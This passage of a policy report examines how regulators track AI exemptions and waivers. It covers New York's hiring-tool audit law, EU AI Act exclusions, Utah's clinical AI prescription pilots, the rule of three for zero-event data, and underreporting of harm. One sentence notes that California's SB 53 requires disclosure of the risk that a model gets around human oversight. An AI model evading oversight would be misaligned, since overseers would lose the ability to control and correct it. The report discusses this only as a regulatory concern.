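Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since a ratio based on a handful of people can be very misleading. As a result, the published reports omitted about 20% of the impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

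### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced its hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with handling complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies' compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the audit also found incomplete records and little enforcement that didn't begin with a complaint. The city agency agreed to most of the audit's recommendations.

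The lack of penalties in the law's first years is therefore almost no evidence that employers were complying. The inaccurate reviews are more worrying than the poor handling of complaints, because they suggest that the agency could review a company and still miss a problem, which more complaints wouldn't fix.

Enforcement may be improving. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the agency as increasingly aggressive, with more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. That makes action on hiring tools more likely, although WilmerHale was describing the agency's enforcement in general.

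The EU has avoided one of New York's mistakes because the AI Act requires providers to register their exemptions in a database. New York City has no central collection of audits and no list of employers that consider themselves exempt. An EU authority could draw 50 recruitment tools from the database, request their assessments and test whether any of the tools rank people, though it would still miss companies that never registered. The EU also has an advantage because it regulates the company that built the software, which knows how it works. In New York, the duty falls on employers that mostly rent their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the training data.

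### Uses outside the AI Act

Some systems never reach the classification test because the AI Act doesn't apply to them. The broadest exclusion is for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It covers private contractors as well as governments, and exists because national security remains the responsibility of member states. Because of the word "exclusively", the exclusion doesn't cover a city police force that uses the same facial recognition system as an army. The excluded uses include some of the most dangerous ones, so the Act's design concentrates risk there. The Act provides no count of these systems or their failures, and whether anyone supervises them depends on national law.

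The act excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company could therefore test its ranking tool on old job applications without following the act, but the second exclusion wouldn't cover a test on current applicants.

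The open-source exclusion doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. A company therefore can't escape the high-risk rules by publishing the code of its ranking tool. But if a provider decides that its document sorter isn't high-risk, releasing it under an open-source licence seems to exempt it from the whole act, including the duty to register that decision. If authorities accept that reading, a provider could misclassify a free tool without leaving any entry in the database.

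The exclusions also matter for powerful models that a developer uses only inside its own company. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own hiring in the EU is covered, because using an AI system for one's own purposes there can count as putting it into service. But the act's duties for general-purpose models apply only when a developer places a model on the EU market by supplying it to others. A California developer that used its most capable model only internally, to write code and run experiments in the state, would probably fall outside those duties, and one doing the same in Europe could argue that the work was research. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. By default, they must also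 send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The developers still write the assessments, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

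## What monitoring kept these routes visible

Regulators have seen most clearly the routes where someone must file a record of each use. A surplus lines broker files every policy, for example, whereas a New York employer that considers itself exempt from the hiring law files nothing. But a regulator can know how often a route is used without knowing whether it harms anyone, and evidence of harm achieves little if nobody has decided what action it should lead to.

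The table compares eight cases. Some of the duties listed for the EU's AI Act haven't started yet. AI liability insurance has no row because nobody publishes separate figures for it.

| Route | Who must register | Activity counted | Who reports harm | Who checks | What ends or tightens the lighter treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus lines insurance | Brokers, who need a licence | Policies and premium | Nobody reports losses that policies left uncovered | Tennessee compares brokers' filings with insurers' data | An insurer stops meeting the eligibility rules |
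| Private credit | No common register | Estimates of loans outstanding | Fund managers, when they write down loans | National authorities, with incomplete data | No common trigger |
| EU AI sandboxes | Every participant | Tests in each sandbox | National authorities, in annual reports | The authority that supervises the test | A serious risk that the developer can't reduce |
| Utah clinical pilots | Each company, by contract | Requests accepted and denied | The company, if it learns of harm; patients can complain | Company physicians, state officials and some outside auditors | Newer pilots need a pass mark before review loosens; the state can end any pilot |
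| Wellness chatbots | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody has to tell the FDA | Nobody before sale | A claim to treat a disease |
| Self-driving cars | Companies named in the federal crash-reporting order | Crashes, but not miles | The company | NHTSA, if it investigates | A state suspends testing, as Arizona did with Uber |
| AI Act self-classification | Providers that exempt a listed system | Systems, but not how often people use them | Nobody, under the high-risk rules | National authorities, if they doubt the classification | A finding that the system is high-risk |
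| New York hiring tools | Nobody | Nothing | Applicants, if they suspect a breach | Independent auditors, if the employer accepts that the law applies | A finding that the employer broke the law |

Utah's newer pilots have the fullest row and wellness chatbots the emptiest, although far more people use chatbots.

### Five steps in order

A regulator should start with a register of who is using the exemption or waiver. Without one, it can't tell a company with nothing to report from one that ignored the rules, which is why nobody could calculate a compliance rate for New York's hiring law.

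Utah's draft law on clinical AI would make each hospital keep its own register of AI tools. According to Nonalgorithmic, the hospital would have to record each tool's version, which patients it uses the tool on, who may act on the output and who hears about failures. The version matters because if a company updates its software in June, an injury in May may reveal little about the product in use in July.

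Next, the regulator needs a measure of activity, which the federal crash reports on self-driving cars lack. The best unit is whatever exposes someone to harm, such as a mile driven or a prescription renewed. Insurance premiums and the number of companies are poor substitutes, because one policy or company can affect far more people than another.

Incident reports come third. Without them, a regulator can see a route grow but not what harm it does, which is roughly the position of the surplus lines stamping offices. Their usefulness depends heavily on what counts as an incident. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for US states, defines an adverse event to include a serious risk of harm as well as harm itself, and specifically mentions "failure to escalate care". Under that definition, a chatbot that told someone with chest pain to rest would have caused an adverse event even if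 the person went to hospital anyway. The event also needs only to be "reasonably associated" with the service, so a company couldn't wait for proof that its AI was to blame before reporting it.

Other proposals focus on developers of the most powerful models. Legilist's *HB 286* (2026) describes a Utah bill on frontier-model transparency and whistleblower protection that would also make developers report certain safety incidents to the state's AI office. A June 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have third-party auditors check that developers follow their plans for catastrophic risks, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. It would also override state laws on AI model development, possibly including bills like Utah's. Neither proposal seems to cover a small company that uses someone else's model to renew prescriptions, so they would add little information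 about most of the routes in the table.

Fourth, someone other than the company has to check its figures. Doctronic's own physicians produced the first results of its prescription pilot, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has since begun an independent review. The reviewers will need to examine more than how often physicians agree with the AI. The American College of Physicians warned that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

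Hospitals could help with monitoring because they hold records of later visits and admissions, which a company that only renews prescriptions may never see. In October 2026 Utah signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

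Under Utah's draft law, a review isn't meaningful if it covers only a sample of an AI's outputs, or if the clinician has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. That makes sense for protecting individual patients, since physicians who check 10% of renewals can't stop a mistake in the other 90%. But checking a random sample is still useful for monitoring, because it can give a good estimate of how often the AI makes mistakes.

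The last step is to write down in advance which result triggers action. Utah officials can modify or cancel the Doctronic pilot if it misses safety benchmarks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). But the original contract did not give numerical values for those benchmarks.

Legion has a much clearer test. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with Legion's AI on over 98% of its first 250 requests, so it fails at the fifth disagreement. An AI that physicians would agree with 97% of the time in the long run would still have about a 13% chance of passing, and one with a long-run rate of 99% would have about an 11% chance of failing. The 97% AI would almost certainly fail over the next 1,000 requests, where at most nine disagreements are allowed.

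An expiry date is a simpler trigger because nobody has to prove that anything went wrong. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows a single extension of up to 12 months, so the waiver must end by October 2027 unless the parties change the terms. If Doctronic breaks its obligations before then, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The waiver ends if the plan isn't good enough. These intermediate steps are useful because a regulator may hesitate to act if its only option is to close a business.

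### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an AI has renewed prescriptions for 250 patients and none has been seriously harmed. If the true rate of harm is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is therefore about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, often called the rule of three, to surgeons who reported no complications. It works for samples of more than 30.

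After 250 clean cases, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 1.2%. After 1,250, the number of patients in the first two phases of Doctronic's pilot, it is 0.24%. Excluding a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. A sample that large is reasonable even for blood pressure tablets, because a service that renewed a million prescriptions a year would seriously harm 100 people at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and 2,400 at a rate of 0.24%.

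Even the 0.24% bound would be generous to Doctronic, because physicians screen the first 250 patients' renewals in advance. The AI acts first only for the next 1,000 patients, and finding no serious errors among them would give a bound of 0.3%. It is also unclear how many of those cases physicians will check. The contract requires them to review every decision afterwards, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10%. If physicians reviewed 100 cases and found no serious errors, they could rule out only error rates above about 3%.

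The cases are also not fully independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second prescription, and some for a third. Three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than one renewal for each of three patients, because the AI may miss the same kidney problem every time.

The bound is also a poor estimate of risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions against using the rule to compare options, because the rule is deliberately pessimistic. A new tool with 250 clean cases has a bound 120 times as high as that of an old tool with 30,000. That difference comes only from the number of cases, and the new tool may well be safer.

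A few patients would come to harm whatever the AI did, so the regulator can't expect zero cases. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes the same problem in a study of an inhaled painkiller. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients, the same number as in Doctronic's first two phases. If none had developed liver problems, they could have ruled out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in a group of that kind, so they added a comparison group of patients who hadn't taken the drug. Utah would need a comparison group too, since some people on blood pressure tablets faint or fall however they renew their prescriptions.

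Serious harm is rare, so a regulator can learn faster from mistakes that someone catches in time. When Doctronic's AI and a physician disagree, reviewers score the case's risk using an established method. If these disagreements became more dangerous over several months, officials could act before anyone was hurt.

### Harm that nobody detects

The rule of three assumes that people detect and report every serious harm. If they detect and report only a fraction d, the rate of reported harm is p × d, and the upper bound on the true rate p rises from 3/n to 3/(nd).

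| Cases with no reported harm | Upper bound if every harm is reported | Upper bound if one in ten is reported |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If one harm in ten is reported, it would take 300,000 cases with no reported harm to rule out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000. The regulator rarely knows what fraction of harms is reported. Doctronic must report bad outcomes of which it "becomes aware", and nobody knows what share of all bad outcomes that is.

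*Missing data as data* uses burglary to explain the problem. If 99% of a city's residents say nobody has burgled them, burglary there must be rare. If only 10% answer, burglary could be common among the rest. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A state that receives no complaints about a chatbot usually can't answer any of the equivalent questions.

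According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance on drugs also advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. It recommends applying the rule of three to the patients in the drug's studies instead. Voluntary reports can still alert a regulator to an unexpected problem.

Actively looking for harm is better. Utah's office could phone 1,000 randomly chosen patients three months after a renewal and, with their permission, check their hospital records. If it reached all of them and found no serious harm from the renewals, it could rule out a serious-harm rate above about 0.3% without relying on the company. Patients who didn't answer could bias the result, because the sickest may be the hardest to reach.

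### Watching for movement between lanes

An exempt category can grow because existing products move into it or because new products launch. A regulator has to count exempt and non-exempt products in the same units to tell which. Suppose the number of exempt hiring tools in the EU rises from 100 to 160 in a year. If the number of high-risk hiring tools falls from 300 to 240, 60 tools appear to have moved, though 60 high-risk tools might instead have closed while 60 unrelated exempt ones opened. If the high-risk number stays at 300, the 60 additional exempt tools are probably new. Giving each product a permanent number that it keeps when its classification changes would settle the question.

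Financial regulators already monitor both banks and nonbanks, and the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) yearly figures cover the two together. For its narrow measure of bank-like risks, the FSB classifies nonbanks by what they do, so a lender can't drop out of the count by changing its legal form. An AI regulator could likewise count every product that ranks job applicants, including those that vendors describe as filing systems.

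Such counts work badly when countries don't agree on what to include, as the FSB found with private credit. AI regulators would have the same trouble if one country counted companies, another counted models and a third counted customers.

Companies avoiding a rule often cluster just outside its scope. The EU limits its relief for small mid-caps to companies with fewer than 750 employees. Suppose that before the relief, about 40 AI companies had 700 to 749 employees and 40 had 750 to 799. If those counts were 58 and 22 two years later, some companies had probably held back hiring or reorganised to qualify. The earlier figures are needed for comparison because companies may cluster at certain sizes for other reasons.

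Deadlines can produce the same pattern. For example, companies might launch many new recruitment tools just before the AI Act's December 2027 deadline and few afterwards. The authority would need to test some of those tools against ones launched earlier to find out whether they were unusually dangerous, because the timing alone wouldn't show that.

Neither check catches a company that misdescribes its product. Random tests of exempt systems can find such cases, but a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. If an authority tested 50 recruitment tools and found none wrongly classified, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would still be about 6%, by the rule of three. If it found five, the best estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. In a register of 1,000 tools, that would mean roughly 100 wrong classifications, and possibly more than 200. The authority should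 also look for tools missing from the register, perhaps by asking a random sample of employers what software they use.

### Objections and cheaper designs

Legislators often create exemptions to save small firms money, and heavy reporting requirements could cancel out those savings. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), which gathers views from a workshop and outside experts, warns that organisations may stay out of sandboxes because the time, money and exposure outweigh the benefits. It also notes that there is little robust economic analysis of what participants gain.

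The first steps needn't cost much, though. A company could register with a one-page form, and most software companies already have usage counts in their logs. The regulator could pay for random checks itself and ask for detailed reports only after a serious incident or once a product passed 10,000 users. This would leave very small products almost unsupervised, which is acceptable for a tool that sorts documents but not for one that prescribes anticoagulants.

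Some companies don't need a sandbox. *Learning from Practice* (2025), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, recommends cheaper services for straightforward legal questions. Britain's data protection regulator, for instance, answers innovators' novel questions within 15 working days. If the answer shows a company how to comply with the ordinary rules, the regulator has one fewer exempt product to monitor.

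Companies may also withhold bad news, which is a harder problem. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership lists enforcement, the loss of commercial secrets and bad publicity among companies' fears about joining a sandbox. A badly chosen trigger for ending a waiver makes this worse. If the trigger is three reported injuries, the company that looks hardest for injuries may be the first to lose its waiver. Regulators should therefore base the decision mainly on evidence the company doesn't control, such as random file reviews and follow-up calls to patients. They can also be lenient with companies that report promptly and punish those that conceal harm. Protection for whistleblowers, as in Utah's HB 286, would give regulators another source of evidence.

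The CybeRights Center note favours confidential technical reports for regulators, together with a substantive public version. It also calls for standard exit reports that include failures, and several contributors argue that a sandbox with only success stories isn't doing its job. The note firmly opposes weakening a rule just because it is hard or expensive to follow, since companies may only need clearer guidance. Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the regulator is being too lenient, so it shouldn't cover the number of users or serious incidents.

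Close supervision can also look like endorsement. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership lists greater investor and consumer confidence as a benefit of sandboxes, but that confidence is premature if the regulator has only agreed to let a company test whether its product is safe. Utah says its agreements aren't endorsements, and Doctronic's contract bars the company from mentioning the agreement in advertising or the media without written approval. These precautions probably have a limited effect, because the state itself announces the pilots and news organisations report them.

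Officials may also grow attached to a pilot they negotiated. Utah's AI office has formed a joint working group with the medical board that wanted Doctronic suspended, which should add some scepticism. The group would be more useful if it could see the raw cases and publish its disagreements. Patients need something simpler, such as a notice before they start that states the number of renewals so far and whether a physician will check theirs before it goes to the pharmacy.
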